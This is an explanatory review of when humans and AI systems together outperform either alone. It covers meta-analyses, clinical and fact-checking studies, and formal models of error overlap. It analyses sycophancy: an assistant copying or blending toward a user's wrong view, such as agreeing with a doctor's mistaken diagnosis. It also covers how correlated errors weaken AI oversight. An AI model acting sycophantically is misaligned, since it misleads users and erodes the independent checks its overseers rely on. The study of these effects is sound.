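# Human-AI complementarity when the assistant adopts the user's biases

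## What complementarity is and how often it is found

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. It can arise only if the two make different mistakes and if something (the person, a formula, a routing rule) tends to pick the right answer when they disagree. Language-model assistants may not meet the first condition, because they often drift toward what their user already believes and so can repeat the user's mistakes instead of correcting them.

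*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared diagnoses from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written patient cases. The cases and some 40,000 physician answers came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for each case. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of the cases in which the model missed it, an individual physician had named it, usually in first place. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

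The researchers then merged the lists with a scoring rule that gave a diagnosis more weight the higher it ranked in a list and the better its source had done on other cases. One physician plus one model was more accurate than either alone, although four of the five models were already more accurate than the average physician. Correct answers gained weight because they named the same disease, while wrong answers were spread over thousands of possible diseases. The gain in real clinics is probably no larger than this, since the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and leave out routine ones.

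### Two benchmarks

The person alone has accuracy *h*, the AI alone has accuracy *a*, and the two together have joint accuracy *j*, the share of final answers that are right when both contribute. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, requires *j* > max(*h*, *a*). A weaker result, human augmentation, requires only *j* > *h*, meaning that the person does better with the AI than without it.

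The gap between augmentation and complementarity is large in practice. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%. If the person copies every answer the AI gives, joint accuracy is 80%, a gain of twenty points that comes entirely from the AI. If the person occasionally overrules the AI, usually wrongly, joint accuracy might be 75%, which still counts as augmentation even though the AI would have done better alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that when the AI is more accurate, beating the unaided person doesn't explain why the person should be involved, legal and ethical reasons aside. Those reasons can be good, and where they rule out full automation, it is sensible to measure augmentation, though this is not a measure of complementarity.

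The benchmarks can be far apart, as they were in a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each, half of them with access to a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it and well above those with it, so little of its advantage carried over to the physicians' answers.

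### Three ways to combine two judgments

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises the person by giving an answer, perhaps with reasons or a confidence score, and the person then decides. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the exchange may lead the pair to an option that neither had proposed. The usual worry is over-reliance, where the person stops checking the AI's answers.

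Alternatively, both parties answer every case separately and a rule merges their answers by averaging, voting or weighting. The diagnosis study worked this way. A third arrangement sends each case to only one party, for instance by giving the AI the cases it is confident about and people the rest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes all three as ways to strengthen human checks on AI output, and treats merging answers and delegating cases as two forms of "hybridisation".

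The arrangements can also work together. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker and human raters judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of raters reached 80.6%. To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers sampled its verdict 50 times and counted how often the samples agreed. They then sent the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%, so using the human verdicts there raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

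Giving those raters the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised the total to 91.3%. This is complementarity in the strict sense, with an AI that was clearly stronger than the raters overall. When the raters also saw the verdict and the confidence score, they relied on the AI too much. As they improved with practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping them.

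### How often experiments find it

The standard summary of the evidence from before current models is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier experiments. It covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that reported the performance of people, AI systems and the two together. It expresses each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

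The human-AI combinations performed much better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Using only the stronger of the two would therefore have given better results on average.

Results varied widely around the average, and two conditions account for part of the variation. The first is the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they produced open-ended content, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes that gain is not distinguishable from zero. The second condition, which is much stronger, is whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g*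 = −0.54). Explanations and confidence scores, which much of the field had worked on, made no significant difference.

Two tasks from one earlier experiment illustrate the pattern. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy (73%). People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That skill decided the outcome because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. This explanation is a hypothesis that their data cannot test directly.

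Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, re-examined seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. They prove that if clinicians never change their diagnosis when the AI agrees with it, complementarity holds if and only if, in disagreements, they side with the correct party more often than the wrong one, both when they keep their own diagnosis and when they switch to the AI's. Three of the seven studies showed complementarity, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI.

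In the other four studies, the AI outperformed the clinicians, and their resistance to it did more harm than good. In a study of knee scans, for example, clinicians rejected the AI's advice 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. Deferring to the AI was the better choice in every study. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leaves people unable to identify the cases where it fails.

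The 2024 meta-analysis could soon have become outdated, since most of its systems were classifiers rather than chat assistants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss disappears when the 2024 analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which hinted at a change that the newer evidence does not support.

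That second figure rests on far less data than the headline count implies, because only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments included a test of the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The agents' work was audited on only 30 papers at each stage, and because only peer-reviewed papers were included, few if any of the experiments used the very latest models. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments found an effect in the same direction. Results compared with the stronger party were better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The authors treat this link as exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

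Results within medicine look similar. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone in the trials that compared them.

People and models can still have complementary strengths, even where methods for combining their answers mostly fail. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and model answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% and the model on 65.3%. An ideal selector, which takes the right answer whenever either party has it, would have reached 78.0%, but the routing methods the researchers tried scored on average 0.3 points below the better single party.

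### A less accurate partner can help

The weaker party can still improve a joint decision, despite the loss that appears when the AI is stronger. The standard demonstration comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, oven or bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each trained to varying degrees on noisy pictures, did the same task. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two machines, or one of each.

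The mixed pairs did well because the person and the machine made mistakes on different images. At least five of six people misclassified some images that were easy for the classifiers, while other images were hard for the classifiers but easy for people. The correlation between the two members' underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. As a result, adding a machine to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the machine was the less accurate of the two. A weaker human could also improve on what two stronger machines could do together.

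Confidence helped considerably in choosing between the two parties' answers. At the highest noise level, the mixed pairs were right on 74.8% of images when the model used both parties' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, and on 63.6% when it had only their answers.

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a human-machine pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a different test from beating the better individual. They found it only in a fairly narrow band where the person and the machine had similar accuracy, and adding the weakest classifier, AlexNet, sometimes helped less than adding a second person would have. The band narrows as the correlation between person and machine rises, so they advise that an AI's recommendations should be accurate and also "as independent as possible from human judgment".

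### Where a shared bias comes from

In both the image study and the diagnosis study, the set-up partly protected that independence, because each party saw the case but not the other's answer. Unlike an image classifier, a chat assistant can learn what the user thinks, because people routinely include their own view in the question. The gains described above assume that the AI's answer does not depend on the user's, and they may not hold when it does.

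The answer depends on how the person and the assistant came to share a bias. Both may have had it beforehand. If textbooks describe a disease mainly as it appears in men, a doctor who learned from them and a model trained on them may both miss it in a woman, even if neither sees the other's output. Campagner and colleagues base part of their theory on the assumption that the two judgments are statistically independent given the patient's true state, and they link this to neither party seeing the other's output. But the textbook example shows that keeping the two judgments separate does not guarantee independence.

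*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each draw on part of a common pool of sources. It defines their overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. If the AI keeps drawing on the same pool, that fraction stays roughly constant as the AI improves. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that better models will automatically be more independent.

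The AI can also adopt the user's bias during the conversation. Suppose the model would have named the disease from the case notes alone, but the doctor adds "I think this is just reflux" and the model agrees. The two would have given different answers, but now they give the same wrong one. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Distinguishing a bias the AI already had from one it took from the user requires two answers, a blind answer based on the case alone and an exposed answer given after the model has seen the user's view. A bias the AI already had is present in the blind answer, so hiding the doctor's opinion from the model will not remove it. When the bias appears only in the exposed answer, the model took it from the user and would have given the correct diagnosis without seeing the doctor's opinion.

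## How shared errors limit what a pair can achieve

When a person and an AI make the same mistake, no rule that chooses between their answers can correct it. This is true whether the AI had the mistake beforehand or took it from the user. To work out how much a pair loses in this way, sort the questions by who gets them right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | both right | opportunity |
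| **Person wrong** | risk | both wrong |

The terms "opportunity" and "risk" come from Shi and colleagues. Opportunity is the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, where taking the person's answer corrects an error. Risk is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong, where taking the person's answer introduces an error.

Oracle accuracy is the accuracy of an ideal selector, which fails only where both parties are wrong. With *h* for the person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's:

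oracle accuracy = *a* + opportunity = *h* + risk = 1 − share both wrong

The oracle's gain over the better party is always the smaller of opportunity and risk. If the AI is better, the oracle improves on it by the opportunity, which is smaller than the risk because the AI's lead, *a* − *h*, equals risk minus opportunity. If the person is better, the same reasoning shows that the gain equals the risk. In the AI-oversight questions that Shi and colleagues collected, opportunity was 12.7% and risk 15.5%, so an oracle could add 12.7 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

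The two accuracies alone don't determine this gain. Two parties who are each right 80% of the time have an oracle accuracy of 80% if they fail on the same questions, 96% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they never fail together. Error overlap, written *C* here, measures where a pair falls in that range. It is the covariance of the two parties' errors:

*C* = share both wrong − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

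The product on the right is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. Substituting *C* into the table gives:

opportunity = *h*(1 − *a*) − *C*

risk = *a*(1 − *h*) − *C*

With both accuracies fixed, each extra percentage point of error overlap takes one point from opportunity, one from risk and one from oracle accuracy.

### Why real pairs fall short of the oracle

A real selector doesn't know which party is right. Suppose it starts from the AI's answers and replaces some with the person's. Its accuracy is *a*, plus the share of all questions that are opportunity questions where it switches, minus the share that are risk questions where it switches. When the AI is more accurate than the person, there are more risk questions than opportunity questions, so switching at random lowers accuracy on average.

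Campagner and colleagues applied the same count to a person's final decision and proved the condition that clinicians must side with the correct party more often than the wrong one. They also extended the condition to people who sometimes abandon a diagnosis that both parties gave. In a study of spinal X-rays, the orthopaedist's first diagnosis and the AI's were both wrong in 14 cases, but the orthopaedist still ended with the right diagnosis in 10 of them. A selector limited to those two diagnoses could not have made these ten corrections. In 177 cases both were right, and the orthopaedist ended with the wrong diagnosis in 16 of them.

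Oracle accuracy therefore limits rules that choose between two answers, but a person who reconsiders the case could exceed it. The X-ray pairs still finished below it, with 88% of final diagnoses correct against an oracle accuracy of 95%.

Using confidence to choose between answers helped in the image study by Steyvers and colleagues, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it is not guaranteed to help. They consider yes/no questions and parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that a party is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Any fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into one answer will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party. It can still safely defer to another party that is completely certain,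 since a calibrated party is never wrong when certain.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A person and an AI answer 150 questions:

- On 90 questions they agree with 90% confidence, and they are always right.
- On 40 questions they agree with 60% confidence, and they are right on 20.
- On 20 questions they disagree. One party is 90% confident and the other 60%, and the less confident party is always right. Each party is the confident one ten times.

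Both parties are calibrated, and each is right on 120 of 150 questions (80%). Following the more confident party gives 110 right answers (73%), which is worse than either alone. Someone who knew the pattern would follow the less confident party whenever the two disagreed and get 130 right (87%), which is the oracle accuracy. A party's 90% confidence is accurate across all the answers it gives at that level, but it can be badly wrong for the answers that the other party disputes.

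Peng and colleagues find that successful methods rely either on some independence between the parties or on data about how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. The image study had such data because its statistical model learned from pictures with known labels. An assistant that follows its user undermines both. Its errors are no longer independent of the user's, and a rule fitted to answers it gave without seeing the user's may not work on answers it gives after seeing them.

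### When the AI copies some of the user's answers

Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes/no questions, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Opportunity is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, and risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Both are wrong on 6%, so oracle accuracy is 94%, 14 percentage points higher than the AI's accuracy alone.

Now suppose the AI sees the user's answer first and gives that answer instead of its own on a random half of the questions, a copying rate of 50%. Its accuracy falls to 75%, halfway between its original accuracy and the user's. The AI and the user can disagree only on the questions where the AI did not copy, so opportunity halves to 7% and risk halves to 12%. Oracle accuracy drops to 82%. At a copying rate of 100%, the AI only repeats the user, so its accuracy and the oracle accuracy both equal the user's 70%.

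The table repeats the calculation for a stronger and a weaker AI, with the same user:

| AI's blind accuracy | Copying rate | AI's exposed accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 14% | 24% | 94% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 7% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 82.5% | 1.75% | 14.25% | 84.25% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 28% | 18% | 88% |
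| 60% | 50% | 65% | 14% | 9% | 79% |
| any | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

In every row, the loss of oracle accuracy equals the copying rate times the original risk. Copying lowers oracle accuracy only where the user is wrong and the AI would have been right, because when the user is right, the pair already has the correct answer. If the AI with 80% accuracy copied only on the questions where it was wrong and the user was right, it would reach 94% by itself. Random copying is a simplification, and a real assistant's effect on oracle accuracy depends on how often it abandons a right answer for a wrong one.

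For the 80% AI, the 12-point loss at half copying consists of 5 points of the AI's own accuracy and 7 points of opportunity. For the 95% AI, the loss is 14.25 points, of which 12.5 are the AI's own accuracy. There was little opportunity to lose, because the person could rarely correct such an AI even without copying. With a strong assistant, then, copying does harm mainly by turning correct answers into wrong ones, which would affect even a user who accepted everything the assistant said.

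When an AI is less accurate than its user, copying the user raises the AI's accuracy, from 60% to 65% in the example, but lowers oracle accuracy from 88% to 79%. A test that scored only the AI's answers would show an improvement, even though the AI can now add much less to the pair's accuracy.

Copying also makes agreement less informative. When the user and the 80% AI answer without seeing each other's answers, they agree on 62% of questions and are right on 90% of those. When the AI copies the user's answer half the time, they agree on 81% of questions but are right on only 78% of those. When the AI always copies, they always agree, so their agreement adds no information beyond the user's own 70% accuracy.

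### When the AI blends its estimate with the user's

When an AI copies the user's answer to a yes/no question, its reply doesn't show whether it would otherwise have disagreed. A numerical estimate can preserve more information about the AI's own answer.

Suppose a user estimates a cost at 100. The AI's own estimate would have been 140, but after seeing the user's number it reports 120, giving each estimate half the weight. Someone who knows the blending weight can undo this:

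(120 − 0.5 × 100) / 0.5 = 140

If a user estimates 100 and an assistant would have estimated 140, the assistant might move halfway toward the user and answer 120. A user who doesn't know about this shift may treat 120 as a separate opinion and average it with their own 100, which gives 110. Averaging the two original estimates would have given 120. The user's estimate has three quarters of the weight in the 110 because it was counted once in the assistant's answer and again in the user's average.

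This mistake is a form of correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same source. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models it as counting the shared part twice. Careful reasoners can make it too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a user who is an ideal Bayesian reasoner goes wrong when the AI, without their knowledge, picks its evidence to fit their belief.

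If the user's and the AI's original estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, an equal blend has half the error variance of either one, the lowest that any weighted average of the two can achieve. If the user then averages the blended number with their own estimate again, the variance rises from 50% to 62.5% of a single estimate's, so the user would do better to accept the AI's blended number unchanged.

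To undo the blend, the user also needs to know the weight fairly precisely. Suppose the user estimated 100 and knows only that this estimate counted for between 30% and 60% of the report. A report of 120 could then come from an original AI estimate anywhere from about 129 to 150. The same problem arises if the weight changes from one question to the next.

Asking more assistants helps less when they all share the user's errors. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose ten assistants each average the user's estimate with an independent estimate of their own, and all the original errors are equally large. The errors in their reports then have a correlation of 0.5, and the ten reports together are less informative than two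 independent reports of the same quality. Averaging the reports removes most of the assistants' own errors, but half of the user's error remains however many assistants the user asks.

### When the AI's quality is uncertain

A person can often compare an AI's estimates with their own more easily than with the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare those predictions with their own, but has to run the experiments to learn which predictions were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person in this position can be sure of gaining from the AI.

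In the main model, θ is the true quantity, *x* is the person's forecast of it and *y* is the AI's. Both forecasts reflect the truth with normally distributed error. The model scales *x* so that it is the best forecast the person can make alone. The person knows how variable each forecast is and how the two vary together. The only unknown is Cov(θ, *y*), the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, for which the person has a range of plausible values. The aim is to find a rule that uses *y* and has a lower average squared error than *x* alone for every value in that range.

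The useful part of the AI's forecast is its residual, which is what remains after subtracting the part that the person's forecast already predicts:

*r* = *y* − [Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*x*)] · *x*

The person then forecasts *x* + *b* · *r*, where *b* is a small positive weight. If the AI's forecast is higher than the person's own would lead one to expect, the person moves up a little. This helps only if the truth also tends to be higher than *x* in those cases, so the covariance of *y* with the person's error, θ − *x*, has to be positive. Byun and Wilder show that:

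Cov(θ − *x*, *y*) = *u* · Cov(θ, *y*) − Cov(*x*, *y* | θ)

Here *u* is Var(*x* | θ) / Var(*x*). With the scaling above, it is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's forecast leaves unexplained. The product *u* · Cov(θ, *y*) grows with the AI's knowledge and with how much the person still has to learn. Cov(*x*, *y* | θ) is the covariance of the two forecasts' errors, because the truth is held fixed. It corresponds to error overlap in the case of right and wrong answers.

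If the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, subtracting their covariance makes the right-hand side larger. The person then only needs to be sure that Cov(θ, *y*) is at least some positive number δ. The covariance with the person's error is then at least *u*δ for every plausible AI, and a cautious weight of *b* = *u*δ / Var(*r*) guarantees an improvement. When the person's forecast is too high, the AI's error tends to be in the opposite direction, so the residual tends to point back toward the truth. The same argument works when the errors are uncorrelated.

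**Positively correlated errors.** Now the shared errors count against the AI. Let γ be the largest error covariance that is compatible with what the person knows. A positive weight that guarantees an improvement exists if and only if

γ < *u*δ

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, the person's forecast explains half of that variance, and δ is 0.4. The condition then requires γ to be below 0.2. For an expert whose forecast explains 90% of the variance, γ must be below 0.04. So the more accurate the person's forecast is, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee.

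The size of the gain also depends on this margin. For rules that add a multiple of the AI's forecast to the person's, the largest reduction in squared error that the person can count on is

(*u*δ − γ)² / Var(*y*)

In the example where the person explains half the variance, the person's squared error is 0.5 if Var(*y*) is 1. The guaranteed reduction in that error is 0.04 when γ is zero. Raising γ to 0.1 halves the margin, which cuts the guaranteed reduction to a quarter, or 0.01.

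The steps of their proof also give a simpler form of the condition. The person can observe how closely the two forecasts move together, and this has only two causes: both follow the truth, or both make the same errors. The less the AI knows, the more of the observed agreement must be shared error. Working this through turns γ < *u*δ into

Cov(*x*, *y*) < δ

A gain is guaranteed only if, even in the worst plausible case, the AI's forecasts covary more strongly with the truth than with the user's forecasts. Close agreement with a user is therefore no reason to rely on an AI of unknown quality, and it can rule out a guaranteed gain.

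In this model, if an assistant always gives weight *w* to the user's forecast, its residual shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size but carries the same information as long as *w* is below 1. A person can still extract that information by comparing enough exposed answers with their own forecasts. Influence that varies unpredictably from question to question is harder to remove, and full copying reduces the residual to zero.

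Byun and Wilder describe using an AI whose errors are positively correlated with the person's as a move towards automation, because the reason for using it is then largely that the person is a weak forecaster. In their simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the combined forecast beat the person's only when the person's information was noisier than the AI's. This case matters most in practice because they found positively correlated errors in both sets of real forecasts they examined and could rarely reverse the correlation by changing the prompt.

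Some of the results extend beyond numerical forecasts and normally distributed errors. Byun and Wilder also study a yes/no choice to invest in a project. Their rule overrules the person only when a pessimistic calculation still favours doing so, and the same margin, *u*δ − γ, determines how often it can. For squared error, the guarantee also holds without normal distributions if the AI's forecast rises with the truth at some minimum rate and its expected error never rises with the person's.

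Byun and Wilder guarantee human augmentation, which compares the pair only with the person alone. A pair could therefore satisfy their conditions and still be less accurate than the AI by itself.

### When the person knows how the errors are related

The difficulty disappears if the user knows the full joint distribution, meaning how both forecasts and the truth vary together. Byun and Wilder prove that the AI then helps whenever its residual has any correlation with the truth, positive or negative. If the AI's departures from the user's view usually point the wrong way, a user who knows this can move in the opposite direction. Positively correlated errors therefore rule out a guaranteed gain only when the user is unsure of the correlation's sign and so can't safely move in either direction.

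Amin and colleagues express the same idea as the marginal value of the AI's information, which is the value of having both sources minus the value of the person's alone. It is never negative for someone who uses information optimally, because they can always ignore the AI. It is close to zero when the AI mostly repeats what the person knows, but it can exceed the value of the AI's information alone. For example, a disease may be so rare that neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis could justify treatment alone, but the two together may justify it if they draw on different evidence.

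An optimal user can achieve complementarity as well as augmentation. In the model of Kong and colleagues, a person and an AI judge yes/no questions from partly overlapping evidence. An optimal user working with the AI is more accurate than either party alone, unless the AI's evidence already includes all of the person's. In that case, the person can at best match the AI.

More correlation between person and machine can be an advantage when the joint distribution is known. Steyvers and colleagues show that, in their image model, raising the correlation lowers combined accuracy if and only if the correlation is smaller than the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. Above that ratio, the weaker party mainly picks up the same noise as the stronger one, and a statistical model that accounts for this can subtract some of the noise from the stronger party's signal. A rule that only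 picks one of the two answers can't do this, so higher error overlap always lowers oracle accuracy when the two individual accuracies stay the same.

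## How far human and AI errors overlap in practice

Human and AI errors should overlap least when neither party has seen the other's answer, and Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in that setting. They paid 416 people to answer questions such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an assistant's last message is deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions.

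The human committees were 62.5% accurate and Sonnet was 65.3% accurate. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. This error overlap of 9 percentage points lowers oracle accuracy from 87% to 78%.

Researchers often rescale error overlap into an error correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two parties fail on exactly the same questions. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models. Pairing Sonnet with people therefore gave an oracle accuracy of 79.1%, while pairing it with Gemini gave only 74.9%, even though Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate. The image study by Steyvers and colleagues also found that machines resembled each other more than they resembled people.

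These figures probably overstate how much people can improve AI oversight in general, because the researchers only wanted tasks with room for improvement. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%, which would leave people almost nothing to correct.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about science, long texts, web facts and deception. Majority votes of lay raters were right on 49.9% of the questions and the model on 68.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would give 77.8% accuracy (the oracle accuracy). The best routing rule reached 69.3%, but the study was far too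 small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the model from chance.

These numbers imply an error correlation of about 0.29, which is lower than in the later study, but the raters also had less opportunity to correct the model. When the model was wrong, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 37% in the later study. The raters were 19 points less accurate than the model, so they got many questions wrong that the model got right, which lowers the correlation without helping the pair. A low error correlation is of little use if the person is usually wrong when the AI is wrong.

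### Which mistakes each party catches

In Shi and colleagues' data on simple household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, and people accepted one that Sonnet refused. People's greater caution explains part of this pattern, since caution helps on unsafe tasks and hurts on safe ones.

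Sonnet was more inclined than people to call reports deceptive when the reports came from a simulated trading agent that had received insider tips. It wrongly flagged 31 reports that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

Xu and colleagues had also found that their raters were better at detecting social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini was better at detecting technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned these findings into written instructions for a language model that assigned each question to a person or an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, its assignments scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that chance could explain. The model also applied the instructions inconsistently. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it changed its choice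 on 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

Routing by confidence did no better, falling an average of 0.3 points short of the better single party across 260 configurations. Each configuration combined a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of calibrating it and a human-model pair. The average understates the shortfall, because the researchers scored each configuration with the routing rule that did best on the test questions themselves.

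One obstacle was that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. On the unsafe robot tasks, people were right on 39 questions where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A rule that treats agreement between a model's answers as confidence will keep the model's answer on those questions. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's answers, always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 questions where people could have corrected the model.

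### Why people and models fail on the same questions

Human and AI errors can overlap a lot just because both find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a person and an AI are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Within each half, their errors are independent. Each is right on 65% of all the questions, and both are wrong on 21.25%, compared with 12.25% if their errors were independent across the whole set. This 9-point difference is as large as the overlap between the committees and Sonnet, although the person and the AI in this example share no belief or method.

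Pooling datasets creates some overlap between human and AI errors because some datasets are harder than others. From the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for each dataset, we can estimate that these differences account for roughly a fifth of the overlap between people and Sonnet. The rest arises within datasets, where the error correlation ranges from close to zero, for a set of only 58 questions on bias and fairness, to almost 0.6 for the robot tasks. It is also low, at a little over 0.1, for judging whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously. Difficulty could explain the overlap within datasets too, because questions in the same dataset also vary in difficulty.

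The cause of the overlap doesn't affect oracle accuracy, but it does affect which remedy could work. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, a more independent AI won't help, though a better scan might. If the doctor and the AI both learned an outdated rule, a differently trained AI could correct the resulting errors.

**Errors in the answer key** also look like shared mistakes. If a benchmark marks the wrong answer as correct on 5% of its questions, a person and an AI who both answer perfectly will both be marked wrong on exactly those questions, giving an error correlation of 1. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with at least 90% correct labels, so up to 10% of the labels in a dataset could be wrong. They describe one robot task, slicing a potato without guidance, where the official answer, to refuse, is debatable. In the preference questions, the "right" answer is the choice of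 one original participant, who had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the raters and models had not seen.

Shared sources are the most important reason an AI's errors may not be independent of a person's. People and language models learn from much of the same writing, so both can pick up a false claim that many websites repeat. Models from different companies have even more in common with each other, because their training data overlap heavily and companies often use similar methods to train them further.

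A person and an AI may get the same questions wrong because they learned from the same sources or because the questions are hard. Counting who is right can't separate these causes, but comparing the wrong answers can help. When a question is just hard, wrong answers should tend to scatter, as they did in the diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues, where there were thousands of possible diseases. If both learned the same falsehood, they should give the same wrong answer. This test doesn't work on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and it can mislead when one wrong option is especially tempting.

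Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

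*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. It also found that a model acting as a judge scores models higher when they resemble it. Both results are reasons against replacing the person in a human-AI pair with a second AI. They don't show whether the errors of stronger models are also becoming more like people's. The correlations of 0.29 and 0.4 from the two rating studies don't show this either, because the studies used different questions and raters.

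### Do human and AI forecasts share their mistakes?

Byun and Wilder report the highest published figure for this overlap. They compared human and AI forecasts on ForecastBench, a set of questions about events such as market prices and political violence, and found a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of expert forecasters and those of GPT-5. Taken at face value, this would mean that the two err in almost exactly the same way and that the AI can add almost nothing to the experts' forecasts.

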